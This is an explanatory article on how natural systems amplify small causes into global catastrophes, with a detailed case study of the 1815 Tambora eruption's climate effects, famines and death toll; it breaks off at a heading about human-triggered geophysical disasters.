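# Natural amplifiers: how small causes could lead to global catastrophe

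## What does it mean for a natural system to amplify a small cause?

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a worldwide scale. Researchers often set the threshold at the death of at least 10% of humanity, which today means more than 800 million people. They usually study asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and advanced AI. Some of these would do enormous damage immediately, while others could start small, such as with one infected traveler, and grow through a process in nature or human infrastructure.

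The 10% figure is a convention. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and its partners, call it arbitrary. They mention a stricter alternative, the loss of at least 25% of humanity together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, use 10% as an anchoring point without insisting on it. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, asks whether an event would do lasting damage to the long-term prospects of civilization, and sets no minimum death toll. By Stauffer and colleagues' figures, COVID-19 killed between 6 and 20 million people, around 0.1% of the world's population, so a 10% catastrophe would be about a hundred times as deadly.

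### Triggers, amplifiers and the people in the way

A trigger is the event that starts a chain of harm, whatever its size. An amplifier is a process that makes the final effect much larger than the trigger. Disaster researchers also use the terms exposure, meaning the people, buildings and crops within reach of the danger, and vulnerability, meaning how badly the danger would hurt them. In a house fire, the trigger might be a dropped cigarette, and the amplifier the spread of flames from sofa to curtains to stairs. The family asleep upstairs is exposed, and a dead battery in the smoke alarm makes them more vulnerable.

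Arnscheidt and colleagues distinguish vulnerability, a property that a system has all along, from amplification, a process that occurs in response to a particular event. The dead battery, for example, was a vulnerability for months before the fire. The distinction blurs somewhat at global scale. Air travel can turn a local epidemic into a pandemic that exposes everyone, and they count that as vulnerability too.

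Vulnerability also limits what we can infer from past survival. Humanity has survived some 200,000 years of asteroids and eruptions, and several researchers infer that the natural risk of extinction must be low. Baum gives one standard estimate of the yearly probability of an event that has not happened in *n* years, 1/(3*n*), which here comes to about 2 in a million. But the estimate assumes a constant risk. The hazards may have stayed much the same, while civilization is only about 10,000 years old and its present worldwide form is far younger. Baum argues that unless a hazard kills everyone outright, the final toll depends on what people have built and how they respond. This is a good reason to doubt that past survival implies a low risk of civilization collapsing, but it does not show that the risk is high. Baum leaves the full calculation to others.

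For the same reason, "natural" is a loose term. An asteroid is natural in that no human activity produced it, but the famine after an impact would depend on grain stocks, trade and governments.

### Four kinds of amplification

The simplest kind of amplification is the release of stored energy. A wooden match gives off about one kilojoule of heat, while a cord of dry firewood (a stack of about 3.6 cubic meters) gives off roughly 20 million. The match heats the wood until burning sustains itself, and after that the size of the fire depends on the woodpile. Snow on a steep slope and a set mousetrap work the same way.

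Positive feedback is a loop in which a change causes more change in the same direction. When a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up the speaker's sound, the electronics amplify it, and the microphone picks it up again, until the speaker howls. "Positive" is a mathematical term here and doesn't mean that the result is good. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as a thermostat does when it switches off the heater. Arnscheidt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a ball that rolls back after a push if it sits in a valley but keeps going if it sits on a hilltop.

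In self-replication, a thing makes copies of itself and the copies make more copies. Yeast does this in bread dough, and so does a virus spreading through a school. Ten doublings multiply the starting number by about a thousand, and thirty by about a billion, which is why the early stages look harmless.

A cascade is a sequence in which each failure causes others. For example, one car brakes hard in fog, the next runs into it, and soon forty are wrecked. The damage travels along connections between things that were already there, without anything copying itself. Such connections usually exist for good reasons. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow a thought experiment about a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them together makes each ladder much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. They also cite a real case, the container ship *Ever Given*, which blocked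 the Suez Canal in March 2021 and cost billions of dollars in lost trade.

Disasters often combine these processes. A forest fire releases stored energy, dries the fuel just ahead of it (a positive feedback) and throws out sparks that start further fires.

### Two formulas

Suppose something changes by one unit and a feedback loop returns a fraction *f* of that change. The returned part goes round the loop as well and adds *f*², then *f*³, and so on. For any *f* between 0 and 1 the sum is

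1 + *f* + *f*² + *f*³ + … = 1/(1 − *f*).

A feedback of 0.5 therefore doubles the initial change (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ... approaches 2), and a feedback of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. Early radio depended on this. *Feedback Systems* (Lee, 2003), a set of course notes on circuit design, describes how Edwin Armstrong fed part of a vacuum tube's output back into its input, an idea he published in 1915. Tubes of the time had a gain of only about five. A feedback of 0.9 raised it to about 50, and 0.99 to about 500. Climate scientists use the same multiplier. *Conservation-Based Feedback-Circuit Decomposition for Linear Forced Systems* (2026), for example, uses it to measure how much repeated exchanges of heat between the air and the surface enlarge an initial input of energy.

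The multiplier is more sensitive to *f* when *f* is close to 1. Increasing *f* from 0.50 to 0.55 raises the multiplier from 2 to 2.2, while increasing it from 0.90 to 0.95 raises the multiplier from 10 to 20. Anyone who uses this formula to claim a very large amplification needs to know *f* very precisely.

Cascades follow the same series. If each failure causes *R* others on average, one initial failure leads to an average of *R* more, then *R*², and so on. When *R* is below 1, the average total, including the initial failure, is 1/(1 − *R*). The average is two failures when *R* is 0.5 and ten when *R* is 0.9.

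The formula gives an average, and few cascades are close to it. If failures strike at random with *R* at 0.9, about four cascades in ten stop at the first failure, and a small number of long ones pull the mean up to ten. Every cascade with *R* below 1 is certain to end. *Same R0, Different Risk*, a model of drug-resistant bacteria in intensive care, has an *R* of about 0.91, so by the formula the average chain is eleven patients long, and each chain eventually dies out with a probability of exactly one.

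Epidemiologists have tested this kind of model on real outbreaks. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, analyzed monkeypox in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo between 1980 and 1984, when people mostly caught the virus from animals and it spread only weakly between people. Field teams had recorded 209 cases in 125 clusters, 84 of which had only one patient. Some clusters contained more than one infection from an animal. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith split those up, which gave 147 chains with an average of 1.4 cases each. Solving the formula for *R* using that average gives 0.30. Health workers can therefore estimate how well a disease spreads by counting the sizes of outbreaks, without tracing who infected whom.

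Once *R* reaches 1, the sum has no finite value and the formula no longer applies. A chain may still die out by chance, but it may also grow until something else stops it. For measles, a small drop in immunity can raise *R* from below 1 to above it. A common textbook figure is that one patient infects 15 people where nobody is immune. If 95% of the population is immune and people mix evenly, *R* falls to 0.75 and an imported case leads to a chain of four cases on average. At 90% immunity, *R* is 1.5 and an epidemic becomes possible.

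Many communities in the United States have recently crossed that line. *Measles Update* (2025) counts 800 cases nationally to mid-April of that year, of which 48 were imported and 654 belonged to one outbreak in Texas, New Mexico and Oklahoma. Larger outbreaks typically follow when an imported case reaches a close-knit community with low vaccination, according to the same report. CIDRAP, in *US ‘highly likely’ to lose measles elimination status this fall, analysis warns* (2026), traced the epidemic to two imported cases in Texas in early 2025 and reported its spread to 45 states. In November 2026 the country lost the elimination status it had held since 2000, with more than 5,400 cases that year, as CBS News reported in *The U.S. has lost measles elimination status* (2026). Travelers had been bringing measles into the country throughout those years, but it now spread further because fewer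 of the people around them were immune.

### Why most amplification stops early

Both formulas assume that each round works exactly like the one before. Over enough rounds, that is never true.

Some systems saturate. The howling loudspeaker gets only as loud as its electronics allow. The general point came out in a dispute about climate. Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker had argued in 2007 that, because 1/(1 − *f*) shoots upward as *f* nears 1, small uncertainties about feedback must leave open the possibility of extreme warming. Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, replied that the formula is only the first term of a longer expression, and that near *f* = 1 the terms it leaves out are the ones that matter. Keeping just one more of them gives

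(1 − *f*) × *T* + *a* × *T*² = *push*,

where *T* is the response, *a* measures how far the system departs from a straight line, and the units are chosen to keep the equation short. Set *f* at 0.99, *a* at 1 and the push at 0.01. The simple formula predicts a response of 1, a hundredfold amplification. The fuller equation gives about 0.095. At *f* = 1, where the simple formula gives infinity, the fuller one gives 0.1. There is still amplification, but nothing runs away.

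Zaliapin and Ghil conclude that a small disturbance cannot produce a large response unless the system is already at or near a tipping point, a threshold past which it moves to a different state largely under its own dynamics. They illustrate this with a deliberately crude climate model that has two stable states, the present climate and a frozen Earth. In the model, the boundary between them lies about 10°C below today's average temperature, so a slight cooling fades and only a huge one freezes the planet. Particular ecosystems and ice sheets may be closer to their own thresholds. The strength of a feedback also depends on the system's current state. *Target atmospheric CO2* (2008) states that the measured strength of the Earth's fast climate feedbacks, such as water vapor and sea ice, holds only for temperatures not too far from the present.

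Other processes stop when they run out of fuel. If a bacterium and its descendants divided every twenty minutes, they would outweigh the Earth in under two days. In a dish, the colony stops growing when the sugar is gone. Monkeypox may similarly have run out of susceptible people within households. That could explain why all of the models Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith fitted predicted more long chains of transmission than field teams had seen, though they say they could not tell from the data.

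Some processes are also interrupted, by accident or design. A fire may reach a river, or nurses may isolate a patient. Power engineers build grids so that one failure rarely spreads. In *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017) found that 84% of line-outage cascades in 14 years of records from a large North American utility ended with their first generation of failures. Stauffer and colleagues call deliberate measures like these "circuit-breaker" actions and urge governments to look for more of them.

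### Which hazards might escalate: the 2023 UN briefing

Stauffer and colleagues surveyed experts to try to identify cases where amplification might not stop early. They started from a list of 302 hazards, ranging from floods to food contamination, that UNDRR and the International Science Council had drawn up. Their survey asked specialists in groups linked to UNDRR which hazards could escalate into a global catastrophe, and by what mechanism. They used 254 responses, along with a literature review and two rounds of expert discussion.

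The briefing presents the ten hazards on which respondents agreed most:

- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms
- nuclear agents and nuclear winter, radiation agents, infrastructure disruption, and hazards of the "internet of things" (everyday devices with network connections)
- international armed conflict, and the environmental damage it causes

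The order is not a ranking. Respondents also named climate change and AI as missing from the original list, and Stauffer and colleagues treat both as forces that can worsen many other hazards. (The list itself has since changed: UNDRR's *Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs)* (2025) cover 281 hazards.)

They then drew ten shared traits from the ten hazards and the literature. Three describe amplification or vulnerability directly: exponential growth and self-propagation, rapid cascades across sectors, and the ability to overwhelm emergency response. Five others are global reach, irreversible change in societies, the erosion of trust between countries, uncertainty, and the need for governments to share responsibility. The last two are novelty and an origin in technology, which do not fit volcanoes. Some of the traits are nearly circular, since a hazard picked for its potential to cause global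 catastrophe will have global reach.

The survey is weaker evidence than "10 of 302" suggests. Agreement meant the share of people answering about a given hazard who said it could escalate, and the number of answers per hazard was small. All 26 people who answered about armed conflict said yes. Even if they had been a random sample of experts, which they were not, that result would not be surprising if about one expert in ten disagreed. A hazard needed only five answers to be included, and five out of five would also have scored 100%. Respondents split almost evenly on flash floods, 38 to 39. It is hard to see how a flash flood could kill a tenth of humanity, so many respondents probably took "escalate" to mean something milder. The ten hazards include no asteroid or comet impacts, although these are a standard topic in the field, and a hazard's absence from the ten does not show that it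 is safe.

A deeper limit is that the experts were judging a kind of event none of them has observed. The past disasters in the briefing, including the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016 and the 2008 financial crisis, all stopped well short of global catastrophe, as Stauffer and colleagues point out. The experts' answers are useful for deciding what to study, but they are weak evidence about what would happen.

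### Small is not the same as cheap or controllable

Discussions of small causes and large effects can confuse three properties of a trigger. A trigger is small if it is slight compared with its effect, cheap if someone with modest means could supply it, and controllable if that person could also choose when and where it acts, with some idea of what would follow. A trigger can easily be small without being cheap or controllable.

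The 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia happened at a single mountain but disturbed the weather of distant continents, and no one could have bought or arranged it. The *Ever Given* was tiny compared with world trade, but it was one of the largest container ships afloat, and it ran aground by accident. No one spent anything to cause the two measles cases in Texas, but no one chose them either, and no one could have distinguished them in advance from the many imported cases that did not lead to outbreaks.

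Hindsight makes small causes look more powerful than they are. After an avalanche, rescuers can often name the skier who set it off, but dozens of others may have crossed the same slope that week. That skier's crossing looks like a powerful cause because everyone has forgotten the others. Someone who wanted to start an avalanche could not have known beforehand which crossing would do it.

Sensitivity also makes a system harder to control. If Zaliapin and Ghil are right that small pushes have large effects only near a tipping point, then most of the effort goes into bringing the system to that point, which for a climate or an ocean takes enormous forces over a long time. Once the system is there, any other small push can tip it too. On a slope where one skier could set off an avalanche, a gust of wind or a warm afternoon may do so first.

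To reach 800 million deaths, a tenfold amplifier would need a trigger that killed 80 million people by itself. For people with modest resources to cause a global catastrophe, the multiplier would have to be in the millions, far more than ordinary feedback provides. A large store of energy, sustained replication or the crossing of a major threshold might provide it. Even then, someone would have to be able to supply the trigger, and the chain would have to get past the limits and interruptions that stop nearly all others.

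## What did the 1815 eruption of Tambora do to climate and harvests?

Tambora is a volcano on Sumbawa, an island in present-day Indonesia. Its eruption in April 1815, the largest in recorded history, killed thousands of people around the mountain within hours. Over the next two years harvests failed as far away as Ireland and New England, where 1816 became known as the "year without a summer". The eruption caused these failures by bringing on a volcanic winter, a period of months or years when sulfate particles from an eruption cool the surface. The particles are in the stratosphere, the dry layer of air that begins roughly 10 to 17 kilometers up.

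### From the mountain to the stratosphere

The first explosions came on April 5. Soldiers on Java, far to the west, mistook them for cannon fire and marched out to defend a neighboring post, as Oppenheimer (2016) recounts in *L’eruzione del vulcano Tambora nel 1815*, the Italian version of a 2003 review. The main eruption followed on April 10 and 11. In *Tambora 1815 as a test case for high impact volcanic eruptions*, Raible, Brönnimann and colleagues (2016) estimate that the volcano threw out 30 to 50 cubic kilometers of magma. The summit collapsed, leaving a crater 6 by 7 kilometers across and more than a kilometer deep. Many places within 600 kilometers were dark for a day or two.

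The cold of the following year had much more to do with sulfur dioxide than with ash, which drops out of the air fairly quickly. Raible and colleagues estimate that the eruption released about 60 teragrams of the gas (a teragram, or Tg, is a million metric tons), less than a tenth of one percent of the weight of the magma. The top of the plume passed 40 kilometers, but most of the gas probably settled in the stratosphere at 20 to 25 kilometers. Rain would soon have washed it out of the lower atmosphere, but there is no rain in the stratosphere, so the gas had time to turn into tiny droplets of sulfuric acid, called sulfate particles, which high winds carried around the world and toward the poles.

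The particles reflected sunlight for about three years. Londoners saw vivid orange and red twilights in the summer of 1815. The following year, people in the northeastern United States described a "dry fog" that neither wind nor rain cleared. It dimmed the Sun so much that New Yorkers could see sunspots with the naked eye.

At its thickest, the veil reduced the energy reaching the Earth by about 5 watts per square meter, averaged over the globe. If it then thinned by about two thirds a year, the total energy lost was about 8 × 10²² joules, several hundred times the heat in the magma. The release of stored energy explains the destruction on Sumbawa, but the worldwide cooling happened because a thin veil blocked some of the Sun's energy.

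A volcanic sulfur cloud becomes less efficient at blocking sunlight as it gets thicker. Tambora released about 3.5 times as much sulfur dioxide as Pinatubo, the Philippine volcano that erupted in 1991, but Raible and colleagues report that it reduced incoming energy only about twice as much. This is probably because a denser cloud forms larger particles, which fall out sooner and reflect less light per ton. *The great 1815 eruption of Tambora and future risks from large-scale volcanism* (Gertisser and Self, 2015) mentions modeling that suggests an upper limit to the effect, which Tambora probably reached.

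Published figures for Tambora's sulfur differ by a factor of two, apparently because of a confusion of units. Oppenheimer gives 60 Tg of sulfur, as does *Climatic Aftermath of the 1815 Tambora Eruption in China* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2017). Raible and colleagues give 60 Tg of sulfur dioxide, which contains about 30 Tg of sulfur.

### Why a short dimming cools the surface less than a lasting one

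A permanent loss of 5 watts per square meter would cool the Earth by several degrees. The Earth cooled less than that in 1816 because the ocean takes years to cool.

A simple energy balance makes the point. Suppose that the surface of the Earth stores heat like a layer of water 60 meters deep. Cooling that layer by 1°C takes a deficit of 8 watts per square meter lasting a full year. Suppose also that for each degree of cooling, the planet sends 1.25 watts per square meter less heat to space, which works against the cooling. Both are plausible round numbers. If *T* is the departure from normal temperature, then

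8 × (change in *T* per year) = *push* − 1.25 × *T*.

With a permanent push of −5, the surface keeps cooling until the two terms on the right balance, at *T* = −4°C. If the push lasts one year and then stops, the surface cools by only 0.6°C. If the push starts at −5 and fades by about two thirds a year, which is closer to what happened, the cooling peaks at just over 0.4°C about two years after the eruption.

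Water vapor, sea ice and the other climate feedbacks also need time to amplify the cooling. Without them, the 1.25 in the equation would be about 3.2, and the permanent push would cool the Earth by 1.6°C, so feedbacks multiply the lasting response by about 2.6. In the one-year case they increase the cooling by only about an eighth, because the veil is gone before they can have much effect.

Full climate models behave similarly. In the simulations that Raible and colleagues compare, temperatures reach their lowest point about two years after the veil is thickest and recover within six to ten years. Land cools more than the ocean, by about 1°C on average, because it has no deep reservoir of heat.

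### How cold was it?

Raible and colleagues estimate that land and sea in the tropics and everywhere north of them were about 0.4 to 0.8°C colder in 1816 than in the previous 30 years. Nobody measured a global average at the time, so the figure comes mainly from tree rings and other natural records. Reconstructions disagree more when researchers compare 1816 with 1961–1990, with estimates for the Northern Hemisphere, or large parts of it, ranging from 0.66 to 1.9°C colder. Part of that cooling predates the eruption, since the whole decade was cold.

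Ships' logs provide an independent check. Between about 1794 and 1833, many captains of the English East India Company recorded the noon temperature on the way to Asia and back. Across the Atlantic and Indian Oceans, 1816 was the coldest year in that record, about 0.6°C below the average for the period.

The best evidence for Tambora's sulfur comes from polar ice. Researchers have found its sulfate in both Greenland and Antarctica, so the sulfur spread over both hemispheres. It is still unclear how much reached each one. Some ice-core studies show roughly equal deposits, while others show more in Antarctica, and in one model most of the particles also go south. Yet reconstructions of Southern Hemisphere temperature show no significant cooling after 1815, whereas climate models usually simulate similar cooling in both hemispheres.

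Raible and colleagues discuss several possible reasons why records show no clear cooling in the Southern Hemisphere. The hemisphere is mostly ocean, which responds slowly, and natural swings in its climate may have hidden the cooling. There are also far fewer tree-ring and coral records from the south, so real cooling may be missing from the data. This doesn't cast much doubt on the northern cooling, but it's a reason to be careful with claims that any part of the world would escape a future volcanic winter.

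### Why some places suffered more than others

Geneva's summer in 1816 was much worse for crops than the half-degree drop in average temperature suggests. Afternoons were 3.8°C colder than in nearby years without volcanic disturbance, and sunrise temperatures were 1.8°C lower. The larger drop in the afternoon suggests more cloud, which blocks sunlight by day and keeps warmth in at night. Rainfall rose by 80%, mainly because it rained on more days. The Geneva figures reflect ordinary cool, wet weather that lasted for most of the summer, rather than freak storms or record frosts.

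The cause was a persistent area of low pressure over northern Europe, which kept drawing in damp air from the Atlantic. Further east, St. Petersburg was warmer than usual. Sea ice in Hudson Strait, in northern Canada, was the worst in a record covering 1751 to 1870, but the whaler William Scoresby found less ice than usual in the Greenland Sea.

Land far from the coast also cooled more than islands did. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* (Wilson, Valler and colleagues, 2023) used a climate reconstruction to compare 30 large islands with places at the same latitude 1,000 kilometers inland. In 1816, the islands were 0.39°C colder than normal and the inland sites were 0.57°C colder.

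Rainfall also changed because cooler water evaporates more slowly. The summer monsoon depends on land being warmer than the sea, so it weakens when the land cools faster. In models of Tambora, global precipitation falls by about 0.12 millimeters a day, around 4% of the usual amount, and much of the drying is in the tropics. *The amplifying influence of increased ocean stratification* also describes weaker summer rains in Southeast Asia.

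Schurer, Hegerl and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling the causes of the 1816 European year without a summer*, tried to separate Tambora's effect on Europe's cold, wet summer from that of chance weather. They searched the records for summers with air-pressure patterns like that of 1816. The ten closest matches had similar rain in central Europe but were only 0.4°C cooler than normal on average, compared with 1.7°C in 1816. The weather pattern can therefore explain the wetness, but only about a quarter of the cold.

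Schurer and colleagues then ran two climate models with and without the eruption. In the first, Tambora raised the chance of a summer as cold as that of 1816 from 1 in 855 to about 1 in 9, a factor of about a hundred. In the second, it raised the chance from 1 in 57 to about 1 in 2, a factor of about thirty. The often-quoted "hundred times more likely" comes from the first model, even though such a summer is less likely after the eruption in that model than in the second. The factor is larger mainly because such summers are so rare in the first model without the eruption. For rain, the factors were much smaller, between 1.5 and 3. The models also differed on whether the eruption made low pressure over central Europe more likely.

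Tambora probably caused most of the cold and some of the rain, and chance strongly influenced which countries had the worst weather.

### Hunger on Sumbawa and nearby islands

Avalanches of hot gas and rock swept down every side of Tambora and into the sea, raising waves of up to 4 meters at Sanggar, on the same peninsula. Stamford Raffles, the British lieutenant governor of Java, sent Lieutenant Owen Phillips to Sumbawa with rice. Phillips concluded that at least 12,000 people had lived in the two districts closest to the volcano and that only five or six of them had survived.

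Elsewhere on the island Phillips found bodies beside the road and villages almost empty, because the survivors had scattered to look for food. Ash had buried the crops. People were living on palm hearts and papaya stems, and were selling horses and buffalo for small amounts of rice. Many were dying of dysentery, which they blamed on ash in the drinking water. The ruler of Sanggar told Phillips that one of his own daughters had starved.

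One relief ship brought 63 *coyangs* of rice, perhaps 120 metric tons. The island had well over 100,000 people, so this was about a kilogram each.

Hunger and disease also killed many people on Lombok, the next large island to the west, and probably on Bali. Java suffered less. Its eastern tip got 23 centimeters of ash and lost much of its rice, but across much of the rest of the island farmers shook the ash off the growing plants by hand, and heavy rain on April 17 washed away more. Wilson and colleagues found no sign of a general food shortage on Java in the following years.

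### Hunger in Europe, North America and Asia

In Europe, the summer's crops ripened late or rotted. According to *Essay on the Sources and Mode of Propagation of the Continued Fevers*, an early medical work, Dublin was 3.4°F (1.9°C) colder from February to October 1816 than in the same months of 1815. Rain fell through most of the harvest season, and in places grain was still uncut in late October. The historian John Post, cited by Oppenheimer, called the result the West's last great subsistence crisis and found that grain prices doubled between 1815 and 1817. Bread was a poor household's main expense, so even many people with regular work could no longer afford enough.

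Switzerland was at the center of the cold. Daniel Krämer's 2015 history of the famine there has a title that translates as "People now grazed with the cattle". Hunger was especially severe in the east of the country, where many families spun or wove cotton for a living and had to buy their grain. In Germany, food cost more in the countryside than in the cities. In the spring of 1817, the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz rode through the Eifel hills and saw starving people searching the fields for half-rotten potatoes.

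In Ireland, poor harvests of wheat, oats and potatoes preceded a typhus epidemic. The physician W. Harty calculated that it infected about 800,000 people, and that fever, dysentery and hunger together killed about 44,300. Lice spread typhus, and hungry people on the move carried the lice from town to town. Harty also blamed the crowds at the soup kitchens. This was a cascade in the sense of the previous section, because the cold damaged the crops and the resulting hunger helped spread a disease that could then kill people who had enough to eat.

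Frost destroyed most of New England's main crops in the summer of 1816. Snow fell at Albany, New York, on June 6, and a Connecticut clockmaker later remembered putting on mittens to work the next day. Frost returned in each of the following summer months. A single frost can kill a crop even when the month's average temperature is mild, and many farms in northern New England were already at the edge of what the climate allowed. Hay was scarce, so many animals died the next winter.

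In China, the famine was worst in Yunnan, a mountainous southwestern province. Gao and colleagues report that it lasted from 1815 to 1817, with widespread hunger in 29 of 88 counties at its height. Some people ate soil. August 1816 was 2.5 to 3°C colder than normal in the provincial capital, and snow lay 70 centimeters deep in Guangxi, where it rarely snows. Gao and colleagues found few records of disaster outside the south, possibly because the effects were mild or because local officials didn't record them. The rainfall evidence is also unclear. A reconstruction from tree rings shows a five-year drought that is mostly absent from one based on a wider mix of sources.

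The popular account of Tambora's effects is weakest on India. The Ecologist's *The Tambora eruption and human history* attributes a failed monsoon to the eruption, along with a deadly new strain of cholera that began to spread from Bengal in 1817 and later reached much of the world. Tree-ring data suggest that India was dry in 1816, but Oppenheimer cites a study that found normal monsoon rains that year and no reports of drought or flood in the region. He also considers the evidence for a link with cholera weak. Troop movements are a simpler explanation for how the disease spread.

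Large areas also suffered little harm. Wilson and colleagues searched for evidence on 31 large islands, not including Sumbawa, Lombok and Bali. They found definite food shortages on four, all in the North Atlantic: Great Britain, Ireland, Iceland and Newfoundland. The three main islands of Japan that they checked had no recorded loss of food production. But they had data on food shortages for only 12 islands, so it is unknown whether most of the islands had shortages.

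### How many people died?

Estimates of the death toll range from about 58,000 to "millions", partly because they count different things. Oppenheimer compares three older estimates, by the Swiss naturalist Heinrich Zollinger in 1855, the volcanologist Petroeschevsky in 1949, and Tanguy and colleagues in 1998. National Geographic (2015) gives a range without a breakdown, and National Geographic (2016) gives the highest estimate.

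| Source | Deaths | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Zollinger | 58,000 | 10,000 killed in the eruption; 38,000 by hunger on Sumbawa; 10,000 by hunger and disease on Lombok |
| Petroeschevsky | 92,000 | 48,000 on Sumbawa; 44,000 on Lombok |
| Tanguy and colleagues | 60,000 | 11,000 killed in the eruption; 49,000 by famine and epidemics |
| Oppenheimer | 61,000 | As Tanguy and colleagues, with 12,000 killed in the eruption |
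| *The amplifying influence of increased ocean stratification* | up to 105,000 | Worldwide, with no breakdown |
| National Geographic (2015) | 71,000–121,000 | No breakdown |
| National Geographic (2016) | "millions" | Indirect deaths from the disturbed climate |

Zollinger and Petroeschevsky agree on the number of deaths on Sumbawa and differ only on Lombok, for which Tanguy and colleagues say Petroeschevsky relied on sources nobody can check. About 60,000 deaths is therefore the best-supported figure for the islands, but it is probably too low because it leaves out deaths on Bali and in eastern Java.

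It also leaves out everyone who died in Europe and China. Adding Harty's figure of 44,300 deaths in Ireland would bring the total to about 105,000, though some of those people would have died anyway. No one has a reliable count for Yunnan. The total could reach the millions only if very many people died in Asia or in later epidemics, and the link between Tambora and cholera is too doubtful to support such a total.

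The world had about a billion people in 1815, so a death toll of 105,000 is about 0.01% of the population. Even several million deaths would have been less than 1%, well below the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe.

### What else was to blame?

The decade was already cold when Tambora erupted. An unidentified volcano had put sulfur into the stratosphere in late 1808 or 1809, and 1809 is the second-coldest year in the ships' logs. The Sun was also slightly weaker than usual. Summers in Asia began to cool in 1811, and coral records from the tropical oceans suggest that cooling there started around 1800. Raible and colleagues conclude that Tambora deepened a cold period in the tropical oceans that had already begun.

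The energy balance above suggests that if the 1809 eruption had been as large as Tambora, the surface would still have been about 0.3°C too cold six years later. It was smaller, so the remaining cooling was probably less than that. One of the models that Schurer and colleagues used starts in December 1814 and includes no earlier eruption, and in that model Tambora alone still made the cold summer in Europe about a hundred times as likely. The 1809 eruption added to the cold in 1816, but Tambora was the main cause.

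The food crisis also had economic causes. Europe had just ended a quarter-century of war, millions of discharged soldiers were looking for work, and trade and manufacturing were depressed. Ireland's harvests of 1814 and 1815 were exceptionally good, yet a doctor named Grattan described the unemployed poor there as starving in the midst of plenty. In May 1816, crowds in eastern England rioted under banners that read "Bread or Blood". The cold spring may have contributed, but the bad harvest can't have caused those riots, because it was too early for that summer's crops to have failed.

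Post knew all this and still argued that the weather set off the famine. The two explanations are compatible, because the cold probably made the hardship after the wars much worse, and that hardship left fewer people able to afford bread after one bad harvest.

Government policy also changed the outcome. Canada had the same June snow as New England but avoided a severe emergency. Oppenheimer, following Post, credits a ban on grain exports from July to September 1816 and a favorable ratio of people to resources. Such a ban helps the country that imposes it but leaves less grain for buyers elsewhere. In England, the authorities responded to the riots with a law that carried the death penalty.

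### How Tambora compares with other eruptions

Two large eruptions, in 536 and around 540, produced some of the coldest summers of the past two thousand years in the Northern Hemisphere. The Byzantine historian Procopius described a Sun that shone without brightness for a year. The short interval between the eruptions probably made the cooling worse. In the simple energy balance above, one Tambora-sized eruption cools the surface by a little over 0.4°C, but a second one four years later brings the total to about 0.7°C, because the ocean hasn't yet warmed back up. Plague reached the Mediterranean in 541, and historians disagree about whether the cold contributed.

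In 1257 Samalas, a volcano on Lombok, erupted on a scale similar to or larger than Tambora's. Researchers had known about its sulfur in polar ice since the 1990s, but geologists did not propose Samalas as the source until 2012, as Gertisser and Self note. The cooling seems to have been modest for so much sulfur, which fits the idea that larger particles limit the cooling.

Laki, in Iceland, poured out lava and gas for eight months from June 1783. Unlike Tambora's, most of its gas stayed in the lower atmosphere, so the eruption did not produce a long volcanic winter. It still devastated Iceland, where fluorine in the fallout poisoned the grass and then the livestock, and the famine that followed killed about a fifth of the population.

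The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo is the best-measured case because satellites could follow its cloud. It cooled the world by up to about half a degree, not dramatically less than Tambora did, but no comparable food crisis followed. The later deaths it caused were mostly nearby. Oppenheimer cites 349 deaths among evacuees in the first twelve weeks, mainly from measles, diarrhea and respiratory infections. The comparison with Tambora is imperfect because Europe had unusually bad weather on top of the cooling in 1816, but the world of 1991 also had far more food in storage and better ways to move it.

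Eruptions much larger than Tambora are known only from prehistory. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* describes super-eruptions as tens or hundreds of times larger than those of recent millennia. The most debated is Toba, on Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. In the 1990s some researchers proposed that it caused a volcanic winter that nearly wiped out humanity, partly because human genes carry signs of a small ancestral population. Later finds have weakened the case. Archaeologists found similar stone tools below and above Toba's ash in India, and evidence that people in South Africa lived through the period. Lake sediments in East Africa show no sign of severe cooling. Estimates from climate models range from a few degrees of cooling to more than ten, depending largely on how big the particles grew. Toba may still have been terrible in some regions, but it is now doubtful that it nearly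 wiped out humanity.

### How often do eruptions this large occur?

Geologists grade explosive eruptions on the Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI), a scale from 0 to 8 based mainly on the volume of material thrown out. Tambora was a 7. Gertisser and Self list eleven known eruptions of about that size in the past 8,500 years. Five happened in the last 1,800 years and six in the 6,700 years before that, so the older record is almost certainly missing some.

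One study, which corrects for eruptions missing from the record, estimates that eruptions the size of Tambora happen on average about every 780 years if Tambora produced 30 cubic kilometers of magma, every 1,500 years if it produced 40, and every 5,000 years if it produced 50. The chance of another such eruption in a given century is then about 12%, 6% or 2%, respectively. Most of this uncertainty is about the size of Tambora's eruption, and much of the evidence for that is on the seafloor.

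Wilson and colleagues use a higher rate, 1.6 eruptions of VEI 7 or above per thousand years, or about a one-in-six chance per century. Their figure comes from a study of polar ice cores, which record an eruption's sulfur rather than its volume. Sulfur is the more useful measure for harvests, but ice cores are an imprecise guide to an eruption's size. The 946 eruption of Changbaishan, on the border of China and North Korea, was nearly as big as Tambora's but left no large sulfur signal in Greenland, while the much smaller 1982 eruption of El Chichón in Mexico left a clear one.

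The chance of another eruption as large as Tambora's this century is probably somewhere between a few percent and 15%. There might be little warning. Nobody has ever monitored a volcano in the months or years before an eruption of this size. Crystals formed when Santorini, in Greece, erupted about 3,600 years ago suggest that large batches of magma were still arriving in the last months before the eruption.

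## Could people set off a geophysical disaster of global scale?

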